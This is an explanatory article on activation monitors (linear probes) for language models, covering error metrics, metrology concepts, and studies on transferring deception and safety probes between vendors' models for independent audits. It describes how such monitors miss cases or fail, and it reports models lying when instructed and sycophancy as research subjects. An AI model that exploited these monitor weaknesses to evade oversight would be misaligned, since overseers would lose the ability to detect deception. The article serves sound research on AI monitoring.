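# Common activation monitors across AI companies: standards, calibration and access for outside auditors

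## What activation monitors and measurement standards are

An activation monitor is a small classifier attached to a language model. It takes as input some of the numbers that the model computes while processing a text, and returns a score for a property such as deception or an attempt to misuse the model. Developers use these monitors to catch harmful requests, and researchers use them to look for hidden behaviour that a model's answers might not reveal. A monitor is normally specific to the model it was trained on, but a regulator or independent auditor would need scores that mean the same thing across several companies' models. Metrologists, who study measurement, have worked out in detail how to make instruments in different places agree, and their vocabulary is useful for judging how far AI monitoring has come.

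### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which updates every token's list using information from other tokens. The model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation, and in current models it usually contains thousands of numbers.

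A prompt of T tokens therefore has T activations at every layer, so a monitor's builder must choose a layer and decide how to combine the tokens' activations. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) averages the activations over all the tokens of a prompt, leaving one list of numbers per prompt.

The simplest common monitor is the linear probe. It computes

score = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number called the bias. The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

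Take a toy model whose activations have only three entries, and a probe with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = −1. For the activation x = (1.2, 0.4, 0.6) the score is

(2 × 1.2) + (−1 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.6) − 1 = 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 1 = 1.3.

With the threshold at 0, a score of 1.3 triggers an alarm, while the activation (0.3, 0.9, 0.2) scores −1.2 and does not. The score is usually converted to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−score), which turns 1.3 into 0.79 and −1.2 into 0.23. Oldfield and colleagues treat the result as an estimate of the probability that a prompt is harmful. A value of 0.79 is an accurate estimate only if about 79 in 100 of the prompts that receive it are harmful. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be checked on data.

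To set the weights, the builder collects prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model, records the activations, and adjusts w and b until the scores separate the two groups. The usual training penalty, binary cross-entropy, is −ln(p) for a harmful example to which the probe assigns probability p, and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. For the first toy activation, with p = 0.79, the penalty is 0.24 if the label is "harmful" and 1.54 if it is "harmless", so a wrong answer changes the weights much more than a right one. Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix, a public dataset with about 86,800 training texts and 1,700 test texts, many of them written to evade safety filters. They trained separately for each of four models, the largest with 30 billion parameters.

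The vector w defines a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far an activation lies along it. A linear probe works well if the model represents the property along one direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that models represent properties this way, and there is growing evidence of exceptions to it. Oldfield and colleagues added terms that multiply entries of the activation together, and on some models this improved accuracy over the linear probe by up to 10% for particular categories of harmful prompt. Most people still use the linear probe as the baseline for comparison.

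Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed their input. Other research groups have used them to look for "sleeper agents" (models with a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off) and to test whether a model internally represents a statement as true. Two groups cited by Oldfield and colleagues ran a probe first and passed only the uncertain cases to a second, larger language model, which saved a lot of computation. Google DeepMind runs probes in production on its Gemini models.

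### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Suppose the toy probe scores ten texts, four of them harmful.

| Text | True label | Score | Alarm at threshold 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 2.1 | yes |
| B | harmful | 1.3 | yes |
| C | harmless | 0.9 | yes |
| D | harmful | 0.4 | yes |
| E | harmless | −0.2 | no |
| F | harmful | −0.5 | no |
| G | harmless | −0.8 | no |
| H | harmless | −1.2 | no |
| I | harmless | −1.6 | no |
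| J | harmless | −2.3 | no |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that set off the alarm, here three of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that set it off, here one of six, or 17%. Both depend on the threshold. Raising it to 1 removes the false alarm on C, but the probe then misses D and recall drops to 50%. Lowering it to −1 lets the probe catch all four harmful texts, but it also flags half the harmless ones.

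AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a monitor's performance without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Here the harmful text scores higher in 21 of the 4 × 6 = 24 pairs (the exceptions are D against C, F against C, and F against E), so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

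AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their scale. Adding 2 to every score in the table leaves the order and the AUROC of 0.875 unchanged, but at a threshold of 0 the probe now flags five of the six harmless texts. Two companies could therefore truthfully report the same AUROC and the same threshold while one flags a sixth of harmless traffic and the other flags five sixths.

A low false-positive rate alone is also not enough to judge a monitor, since most requests to a deployed model are harmless. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a monitor with 75% recall and a 1% false-positive rate produces 75 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Ten cases are also far too few to establish any of these figures. For example, if text F had scored −2.5, the AUROC would have been 0.71.

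### Measuring a kilogram

Metrologists have a settled vocabulary for problems like these, set out in the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which seven international bodies formed in 1997, wrote the text. Weighing is the easiest example for explaining its terms.

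JCGM defines a measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". When a shopkeeper weighs a bag of apples, the measurand is the mass of the apples, but the scale responds to the force on its pan, which includes the weight of the bag and varies slightly with local gravity. JCGM deliberately distinguishes the two because people can correct for the difference once they have stated what they intended to measure. In its example, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the rod is at 23 °C, so the person measuring it corrects for the three degrees.

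A builder may intend a probe to measure deception, but its score reflects whatever direction in the model's activations separated the training examples. If the deceptive examples were also longer or about different subjects, the probe may be responding partly to length or subject. There is no known formula for removing that effect from the score.

The shopkeeper's scale needs to be checked against a measurement standard. JCGM's entry for the term covers objects and systems that realise a quantity with a stated value and uncertainty, such as a 1 kg weight known to within 3 µg. A reference standard, according to JCGM, is the one that an organisation or a place designates for calibrating its other standards. The United Kingdom's reference standard for mass is kilogram-18, a platinum-iridium cylinder that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) maintains as the basis of the country's mass scale,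 according to NPL's *weight calibration* page.

In English, "standard" can also mean a written specification or rule, a meaning that JCGM's vocabulary excludes. French has separate words, *norme* for the document and *étalon* for a measurement standard such as a reference weight. The two meanings are easy to confuse in discussions of "AI standards", most of which are documents. A rule requiring every company to run a monitor would be a *norme*, and it could exist for years without anyone having an *étalon*.

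JCGM defines calibration as two steps. For a scale, the first step is to place known weights on it and record the readings, and the second is to use that relation to convert later readings into masses. If a 1.000 kg weight gives a reading of 1.002 and a 2.000 kg weight gives 2.004, the scale reads 0.2% high, and a reading of 1.503 means 1.500 kg. Both steps carry uncertainties. A calibration can also become inaccurate over time. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in thermocouples, temperature sensors that degrade in high heat, causing their readings to drift by an unknown amount. To measure the drift, NPL sealed a small metal ingot inside the sensor. The ingot melts at a known temperature, which can be compared with the sensor's reading at that moment.

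Traceability links the shop scale to the national standard. Lancashire County Council, which tests traders' scales in the north-west of England, says its staff compare their working weights with more accurate local standards every year, and the local standards with national ones at Teddington every five years. When the council described this chain, it ended at a metal cylinder in a vault in France. Since May 2019, a fixed value of the Planck constant has defined the kilogram instead. JCGM's formal definition of traceability requires a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty". JCGM also warns that a traceable result may still contain mistakes or be too uncertain for its purpose.

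JCGM defines uncertainty as a number that describes the spread of values one could attribute to the measurand, given the information used. It has many components, which accumulate along the chain. If the test weight is uncertain by 3 g and the scale's own readings scatter by 4 g, and the two are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of 3² + 4², or 5 g. Adel and colleagues at NPL insist that a measurement reported without its uncertainty is incomplete. By that rule, the AUROC of 0.875 from ten cases is incomplete until its uncertainty is reported.

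The last piece is the interlaboratory comparison, in which several laboratories measure the same or equivalent items under agreed rules to check whether their results match. These comparisons are routine in industry. Berry, Broome and colleagues report one that NPL ran with the United Kingdom's accreditation service, using steel weights of 500 mg, 50 g, 200 g and 1 kg. Every result matched the reference value except one, for the 200 g weight. Without the comparison, the laboratory that submitted that result might have had no reason to suspect an error.

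*Realization of the kilogram* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison, completed in December 2025, in which ten institutes each determined the mass of 1 kg standards from the Planck constant. They sent the standards to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France, where staff compared them with one another. Six institutes used Kibble balances, which set the weight of an object against an electromagnetic force, one used a related device called a joule balance, and three used nearly perfect silicon spheres whose atoms they could in effect count. Despite using different instruments, the institutes shared a definition of the quantity being measured, a set of objects to compare and a protocol. Even so, their results do not yet agree closely enough for each institute to rely on its own realisation of the kilogram. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the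 Kilogram to be Implemented* (2026) therefore sets a common value, with an uncertainty of 20 µg, in use since 1 March 2026. Laboratories whose values traced back to the old metal cylinder had to lower them by 12 µg, or twelve parts in a billion.

The comparison between mass and probe scores has limits, because mass is unusually easy to measure and a kilogram is the same amount in any object. JCGM's entry on measurement excludes "nominal properties", such as the colour of a paint sample, because they have no magnitude. Ordinal quantities, such as the hardness of steel on the Rockwell C scale or the octane number of petrol, fall between nominal properties and mass. They can be ranked, but the differences and ratios between them have no physical meaning. A raw probe score is at best ordinal. Text A in the table ranks above text B, but nobody has shown that the gap of 0.8 between them corresponds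 to a fixed amount of harmfulness, even within one model. Recall and the false-positive rate have a stronger claim to be measurements because they are based on counts, and JCGM accepts counting as measurement. An auditor may therefore be able to measure how often a monitor makes mistakes long before anyone can measure how deceptive a model is.

### Benchmarks as instruments

The idea that AI evaluation is a kind of measurement, and should meet the same standards, predates the current interest in monitors. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) argued that a benchmark dataset is a measuring instrument. AI researchers regularly rank systems on a benchmark without asking whether the gap between their scores exceeds the benchmark's noise, which is like reporting a length without knowing how small a difference the ruler can register.

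Their example was WS353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 10. Over 1,500 papers had cited it. Researchers normally averaged the ratings, which hid how much the raters disagreed, and checked how well a system's ranking of the pairs matched their ranking by average rating. For a typical pair, the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. For "precedent" and "antecedent", one rater gave 0 and another gave 9.5.

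Welty and colleagues then took four published systems whose rank correlations with the raters' average scores ranged from 0.739 to 0.841, a spread that had looked like progress. They recomputed each system's correlation with every rater separately. The mean correlations ranged from 0.498 to 0.562, each with a standard deviation above 0.1, and no pair of systems differed significantly (p-values from 0.19 to 0.72). They concluded that WS353 isn't precise enough to separate the four systems.

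Welty and colleagues also checked repeatability and reproducibility, which metrologists treat as separate properties. Repeatability is the agreement between results when the conditions stay the same, and reproducibility is the agreement when something changes, such as the operator, the equipment or the date. They collected new ratings from new people under the original guidelines. The average ratings correlated at 0.87 with the old ones, but the average for "Arafat" and "peace" had fallen from 6.73 to 1.19 because the world had changed since the benchmark was made. On a second re-collection, the best system scored lower than the worst had on the original data.

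The four systems kept the same order across all three sets of ratings, which is some evidence of a real difference between them, so I would not conclude that they were equally good. But the order changed when Welty and colleagues kept the original ratings and altered only the scoring method, correlating the distances between word pairs instead of their ranks. The system called CLEAR then overtook the combined system that had led before.

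Biologists have the same problem when they count extracellular vesicles, the tiny particles that cells release into blood and urine. Most of these particles are close to the limit of what instruments can detect, so a small difference in sensitivity between two machines produces a large difference in the number counted. In *Towards defining reference materials for extracellular vesicle size, concentration, refractive index*, Welsh, van der Pol and colleagues (2020) advise stating the detection limit alongside every count and using reference particles to convert arbitrary machine units into standard ones. Recall figures for activation monitors are similarly hard to compare without their thresholds and false-positive rates.

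AI risk assessment as a whole is at about this stage. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the resulting document, had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its section on metrology says that current approaches "generally lack standardisation, repeatability, and precision". It also says that existing benchmarks and audits often have several weaknesses at once: a score may reflect quirks of the test rather than real capability, it may not carry over to real-world use, and the test may not accurately measure an abstract concept such as deception or power-seeking. The last of these is the measurand problem again. According to the document, better metrology would allow more reliable comparisons across AI systems and smaller safety margins. These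 are expert judgements about benchmarks and audits in general, not experimental results, and they do not single out activation monitors. But a probe's labels depend on the same kind of human judgement, so there is little reason to think probes avoid these problems.

### What two companies would have to share

Suppose two companies each run a deception monitor and report its readings to the same auditor. For the readings to be comparable, the companies might have to use the same monitor, test or procedure.

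Sharing the monitor means using one probe on both models, which is difficult because the probe's weights refer to positions in one model's activations. A second toy model might represent the text from the first example with the same three numbers in a different order, (0.4, 0.6, 1.2). The old probe would then give a score of −0.2 instead of 1.3 and raise no alarm, although the text is identical. Activations in real models differ in far more than order. The lists often have different lengths too, in which case the probe cannot compute a score without some translation between the two models.

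With a shared test, each company runs its own probe on the same labelled cases, and the auditor compares error rates. Metrology already uses shared references for quantities that lack an ordinary unit. For example, laboratories report the hormone lutropin in blood in international units based on a World Health Organization reference preparation. An AI test could serve as such a reference only if the monitors responded to its cases as they do to real ones, a property metrologists call commutability.

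A shared procedure would specify how each company picks a layer, combines token scores, sets the threshold and reports the result. A Rockwell hardness number, similarly, has meaning only by reference to the agreed method of obtaining it. Without a shared procedure, two companies can get different results from the same probe, text and threshold. If the toy probe scores a text's four tokens at 1.3, −1.2, −1.2 and −1.2, a company that averages the scores gets −0.575 and no alarm, while a company that takes the highest score gets 1.3 and an alarm.

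## The case for one monitor used on every vendor's models

A single shared probe would be more useful to an auditor than a shared test or procedure. When each company trains its own deception monitor, it also decides what counts as deception. One company might train on blatant lies and another on misleading omissions, and both could truthfully report few alarms. If a regulator trains one probe and uses it on every vendor's models, the same labelled examples and definition apply to every vendor, and no vendor helps choose them.

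A shared monitor would also save work. A native probe, one trained on the model it monitors, needs new labelled examples, a search for the best layer and validation for each new model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) present reuse as a way to spread that work over many models. They also suggest that researchers could develop a probe on available models and data, then use it where access is restricted. However, in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) write that if the labelled texts still exist, retraining on the new model takes little work and is usually better. They think reuse makes sense when the texts have been deleted, can't be moved because of privacy rules, or belong to an outside vendor.

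A regulator might also want a common monitor to keep the labelled examples secret, since companies cannot train their models against examples they have never seen. With a transferred probe (one trained on one model and applied to another), the company never needs to see them. Someone still has to run a set of reference texts through the company's model and record the activations, which requires access to the model's internals.

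### Why a probe's weights do not carry over

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B represents each token with 2,048 numbers at each layer, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096, so half the weights of a probe trained on the Llama model would have no matching number in the Qwen model.

Equal lengths don't solve the problem, because training gives each model its own axes. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* with a small network that compresses each image of a handwritten digit to two numbers. They trained it several times from scratch on the same images. The distances between images were about the same every time, but the whole arrangement was rotated, so the first number in one run did not correspond to the first number in another.

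The same thing happens in language models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a probe trained on one can run on the other without being resized. When Bakker and Louizos moved trivia probes directly between the two, the average AUROC was 0.480, no better than guessing. Probes trained and tested on the same model averaged 0.966 on the same tasks across the models they studied.

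A probe's weights can carry over between closely related models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to the developer's own chat version of each and to a reasoning version from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts mixed with harmless ones that sound alarming, AUROC changed only by between −0.011 and +0.027. Even a probe that is 35 degrees off still registers cos 35°, or 82%, of a separation along the new direction. An auditor may therefore be able to keep using the same probe unchanged when a vendor updates a model, as long as the new version descends from the same base. This result does not cover models that different companies trained from scratch,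 because they share no base.

### The hope that capable models converge

Models use different coordinates but may still represent similar relations between texts. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, surveyed evidence that neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances they assign between the same items agree more. They hypothesize that capable models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, two models might both place "the cheque is forged" near "the signature is fake" and far from "the soup is cold", and a monitor that used only such relations could work on both.

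*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (May 2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that nobody agrees on what the models are converging towards. Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), argue that some of the apparent rise in similarity with model size comes from how researchers measure it, since larger models can score higher by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they estimated the chance level by shuffling the data and corrected for it. The trend then largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry, but remained for measures of whether two models agree on an item's nearest neighbours. The distances to those neighbours did not show the same agreement.

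Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove the trend when researchers apply it to the highest score over many layers. They consider overall convergence an open question.

The dispute matters for a portable monitor that relies on distances to hundreds of reference texts, because most of those texts will not be near neighbours of the text being tested. If two models match on near neighbours alone, that might not be enough. But they only have to match on the relations that separate, say, harmful texts from harmless ones, and researchers can test that directly.

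### Measuring angles to shared anchors

Moschella and colleagues proposed describing each item by its similarity to a fixed set of other items, called anchors, and named this description a relative representation. Bakker and Louizos adapted the method to monitors for language models.

1. Choose k anchor texts and fix their order. Run them through the first model and record one activation for each. The anchors need no labels.
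2. Run a labelled training text through the same model and compute the angle between its activation and each anchor's activation. This gives a list of k angles.
3. Repeat this for all the training texts, and train an ordinary linear probe on the lists of angles.
4. Run the same anchors through the second model. For each text that needs a score there, compute its angles to the second model's own anchor activations, and apply the probe unchanged.

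In symbols, if h(x) is a model's activation for text x and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, the list of angles is

r(x) = [s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(aₖ))], where s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)).

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The list always has k entries, however many entries the model's activations have.

That leaves the choice of layer. A model with 32 layers and one with 48 have no obvious counterparts, and the most useful depth varies with the model and the task. Bakker and Louizos avoid the choice by joining the activations of all L layers end to end before computing any angles:

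g(x) = [h₀(x), h₁(x), …, h₍L−1₎(x)] and R(x) = [s(g(x), g(a₁)), …, s(g(x), g(aₖ))].

For Llama-3.1-8B, g(x) contains 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, and with 300 anchors R(x) contains 300.

A two-dimensional example shows why angles help and when they fail. Let the text's activation be x = (1, 0) and the two anchors' activations be (0, 1) and (1, 1). A raw probe has weights w = (1, 0). An anchored probe flags the text when its angle to the second anchor is below 60°. The table gives the same three texts in the original model and in three imaginary variants of it.

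| Model | x | First anchor | Second anchor | Angles from x | Raw score w·x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 90°, 45° | 1 |
| Rotated by 90° | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | 90°, 45° | 0 |
| Second axis stretched threefold | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) | 90°, 72° | 1 |
| Every point moved up by 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 45°, 18° | 1 |

Rotation changes the raw score from 1 to 0 but doesn't change either angle, so the anchored probe still flags the text. Stretching keeps the raw score the same but increases the second angle from 45° to about 72° (its cosine is now 1/√10), so the anchored probe misses the text. Moving all the points changes both angles.

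Moschella and colleagues state that their method assumes separate training runs differ only by rotation, reflection and a uniform change of scale, none of which changes angles. For shifts, they rely on many networks normalising their activations in a way that keeps them centred. The assumption worked fairly well for word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for single words. They compared about 20,000 words in two systems with different training data, FastText and Word2Vec. A word's two raw lists had an average cosine similarity of 0.01, so they were practically unrelated. After the lists were converted to similarities with 300 anchors, the average was 0.86.

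### Probes moved between Llama, Mistral and Qwen

Bakker and Louizos, at the chip company Qualcomm, tested whether the same method works for properties of a language model's behaviour. They used six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: two Llama models, three Qwen models and Mistral-7B.

In the trivia tasks, a model sees a multiple-choice question, and the probe predicts the correct option from the activation just before the model answers. In the safety tasks, the model responds to prompts from two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. A separate classifier, Llama Guard, labels each response safe or unsafe, and the probe predicts that label. A mathematics task uses a second pool of four models, including Google's Gemma-3-12B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3-7B. The probe predicts, 128 tokens into a solution, whether the final answer will be right. The anchors are texts from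 each task's own training data, 600 for safety and 300 for the other tasks.

The figures below are AUROCs, with each model serving in turn as the target. The third column of figures averages over the probes from all the other models. For the last column, Bakker and Louizos picked the one probe per target that did best on the remaining source models, without using any labels from the target. They call this selection step calibration, but it has little to do with calibration in the metrologist's sense.

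| Task | Native probe, raw activations | Native probe, angles | Transferred, average | Transferred, chosen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

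Replacing thousands of raw numbers with a few hundred angles made the native probes only slightly worse. On the Llama and Mistral pair, where the raw probes had failed, it raised the average for transferred trivia probes from 0.480 to 0.940.

Bakker and Louizos compute how much of a native anchored probe's advantage over guessing remains after transfer: (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5). With a chosen source, the averages were 90.7% for trivia, 88.1% for mathematics and 85.0% for safety. Almost nothing was lost on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, only 59% (0.231/0.391) remained, even with a chosen source.

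Most of that loss came from one target, Llama-3.2-3B, which answered 55.8% of the two-option TruthfulQA questions correctly. Its native probe worked well, but the other models' probes averaged 0.464 on it. Across all the trivia sets, probes transferred better to more accurate targets, with a rank correlation of 0.976.

The transferred probes may mostly detect which option the model is about to choose. That property transfers almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.983 or higher. On the science questions of SciQ, the models chose the right option 95.8% of the time, so a probe that detected only the model's choice would appear to detect the truth very well. On TruthfulQA they chose the right option only 68.8% of the time, so the model's choice and the truth differ more often. They also differ when a model lies, because it then gives an answer other than the one it has worked out to be true. If the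 probes do mostly detect the model's choice, the near-perfect results on MMLU and SciQ are weak evidence that they can detect deception.

AUROC also makes the safety results look better than they would be in use. At a false-positive rate of 10%, native anchored probes caught 82.0% of the unsafe BeaverTails responses. Transferred probes caught 55.4% on average, and 63.5% with a chosen source. On Toxic-chat the figures were 65.9%, 47.7% and 53.0%. An auditor would need some known harmless cases from a new vendor's model to set a threshold that gives a 10% false-positive rate on it. These results also don't establish that a score of 0.7 means the same thing on two vendors' models.

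How well a probe worked on other models depended heavily on which model it came from. On the safety tasks, probes from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.876 on other models, compared with 0.664 for probes from Mistral-7B. A Mistral probe for BeaverTails scored 0.429 on Llama-3.1-8B, slightly worse than guessing.

In another experiment directly relevant to the convergence hypothesis, Bakker and Louizos hid the identities of 600 anchors and gave an algorithm only the distances among them in each of two models. The algorithm correctly matched 20.7% of the anchors across the models, compared with 0.16% for random matching. For pairs of models from different families, it matched between 5% and 10%. Separately trained models seem to share some geometry, but much less than models from the same family do.

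### New vendors, new versions and new data

A regulator would want to use its probe on models nobody had in mind when training it. Bakker and Louizos therefore applied their trivia and safety probes, without changing them, to OLMo-3-7B, Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The trivia probes did as well as before, with average AUROCs from 0.902 to 0.944. On Toxic-chat, the results ranged from 0.876 for OLMo down to 0.669 for GPT-OSS. The BeaverTails results of 0.792, 0.630 and 0.575 are very uncertain because these models rarely write anything unsafe. Each test set of 200 responses contained only about 2 to 10 unsafe ones, except for one that contained none.

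The clearest failure was in mathematics, where probes from the four-model pool scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS, close to guessing, while a native anchored probe scored 0.787. GPT-OSS therefore represents whether its solution is going well, but in a way the other models' probes do not detect. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Bakker and Louizos think this may have contributed, but they cannot separate its effect from that of other differences in design and training.

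Probes transferred to new versions of the same model with less trouble. Researchers trained safety probes on two Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples to make them refuse harmful requests. Raw probes lost between 0.048 and 0.098 of AUROC. Anchored probes that combined six layers lost at most 0.042 on the smaller model and 0.012 on the larger. Using several layers seems essential, because anchored probes on single layers lost up to 0.130 on the larger model, more than the raw probes did.

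Probes did worse when the data changed along with the model. A safety probe trained on BeaverTails' curated prompts scored only 0.651 on another model's responses to Toxic-chat, which consists of real user conversations. Without the change of model, the score was still only 0.702, so most of the drop came from the data. Auditors are likely to face the same problem, because their training examples will rarely look like a vendor's actual traffic.

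Alpman and Altun have since tested the method independently on all 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families, and it performed worse. The median AUROC over four tasks was 0.712, and on XSTest, at a false-positive rate of about 5%, the transferred probes caught 6.2% of unsafe prompts. Training the probe by taking the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations raised that to 40.6%, compared with 86.0% for native single-layer probes trained the same way. Alpman and Altun used neutral sentences as anchors, while Bakker and Louizos had used texts from the task itself, which may partly explain the weaker results. Rotating one model's activations onto the other's (Procrustes alignment) worked better than using angles in all their main comparisons, so the weak results do not prove that probes cannot be transferred between these models.

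### Lies in three model families

None of those tasks involves a model saying something it has reason to think is false. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tests the anchor method on lies, using three small models from different developers: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B. Nyoma collected honest and false answers about 24 facts from geography, science and history, and got the false ones by asking each model to play a fiction game in which the fact was wrong. He then described each answer by its cosine similarity to 48 neutral anchor prompts, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and trained a probe on one model family at a time.

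When Nyoma applied each probe to the other two model families, the AUROCs ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 and averaged 0.933. A probe could score this well by recognising the wording of the fiction game, so he added a second kind of lie, in which the model plays a bluffing game and has to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one game and tested on the other, in a different model family, still averaged 0.821.

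Nyoma's test for prompt length was less reassuring. The prompts that elicited lies were longer than the plain questions, so he padded the plain questions with meaningless filler until the lengths matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer in the pairs with Phi-3 failed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than almost every lie. The filler disturbed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so Nyoma could not tell whether the original result had depended on length or the padding had broken the test, and he lists the case as unresolved.

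The study used 24 facts and three small models, so it gives only a first indication that signals of lying may have something in common across model families. It also shares a weakness with most research on instructed lies. Auditors are looking for models that deceive without being asked, but in both games the prompt told the model to deceive, so a probe that detected the instruction would score well even if it didn't detect any intention to mislead.

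### Adapters that need labels

A compromise is to share most of the monitor and fit a small part to each model. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, ACT-ViT, built to detect wrong answers. It treats a model's activations as an image, with layers and tokens as the two dimensions. A linear adapter (a single matrix) for each model converts the activations to a common length, and a shared network of the type used for image recognition then predicts whether the answer is wrong.

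The researchers had good reason to use all the layers and tokens, because the best single place for a probe varies by model. When they probed Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B at the place that worked best in Mistral-7B, AUROC was about 7 percentage points lower than at each model's own best place.

To test the system on a new model, they trained it on two of these three models, froze the shared network and fitted only an adapter for the third. Over five datasets per model, its AUROC was higher than the best earlier method's in 13 of 15 cases. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, where AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.873. Several other gains were below 0.02.

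However, the adapter needs labelled answers from the new model, so it loses the main saving expected from a shared monitor. Labels are easy to produce for trivia, where a program can compare each answer with a key, but no such key exists for deception. An adapter also weakens the claim that the monitor is independent, because whoever fits it to a vendor's model can influence the readings, and that may be the vendor. Anchors avoid this because they require no fitting on the new model.

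### Larger models and real deception

A sceptic can object that nearly all this evidence comes from small open models and tasks other than deception. The largest companies' best models are far more capable, and their activations are private.

Probes may transfer better to larger models. Bakker and Louizos trained a probe on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and moved it to one with 70 billion. It scored 0.948 on general-knowledge questions, against 0.960 for the large model's native probe. Moving a probe from the large model to the small one gave 0.505. If transfer fails mainly on weak targets, frontier models should be good targets, and a regulator could train its probe cheaply on a small open model. The convergence hypothesis supports the same conclusion. But both Llama models come from the same company, and the task was multiple choice, where probes transfer best. GPT-OSS is also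 stronger than most of the models in the study, yet the mathematics probes failed on it.

The objection about deception is harder to answer. Alpman and Altun found that probes transfer well between models when the label depends on the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, and less well when it depends on what the model does, such as sycophancy, which they defined as switching an answer to agree with the user. When they transferred sycophancy probes using rotation instead of angles, one type's score fell from 0.82 to 0.62 and another's from 0.78 to 0.71. Part of the loss arose because different models switched their answers on different prompts. A probe that has learned which prompts make one model switch will be wrong about a model that keeps its answer on them. Deception is also something a model does, so probes for it will probably transfer less well too. The sample was small, at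 32 claims and four models.

An auditor would also need to know whether a transferred probe works on a particular vendor's model. Bakker and Louizos looked for a warning sign that requires no labels, such as how closely the distances among anchors agree in the two models. The correlation between that agreement and AUROC was only 0.146, its uncertainty interval included zero, and their other measures were no more reliable. They found the failure on GPT-OSS because they could check its solutions against the correct answers. To find the same failure in a deception monitor, an auditor would need known examples of that vendor's model deceiving someone, but a shared monitor was meant to make such labelled data unnecessary.

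## The case for a common test with a separate monitor for each model

An auditor needs labelled examples to check a probe transferred from another model. Those examples could instead help to train a probe on the audited model itself, and that probe would usually be more accurate. A regulator could therefore standardise the test rather than the monitor. It would publish what a monitor must detect, how many cases it may miss and how many false alarms it may raise. For each model, the vendor or an auditor would then build a monitor that met those limits.

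The auditor could then compare models without comparing raw scores. Suppose a share t of a model's responses is harmful, and its monitor has recall r and false-positive rate p. The monitor flags a share f = rt + p(1 − t) of all responses, so

t = (f − p) / (r − p).

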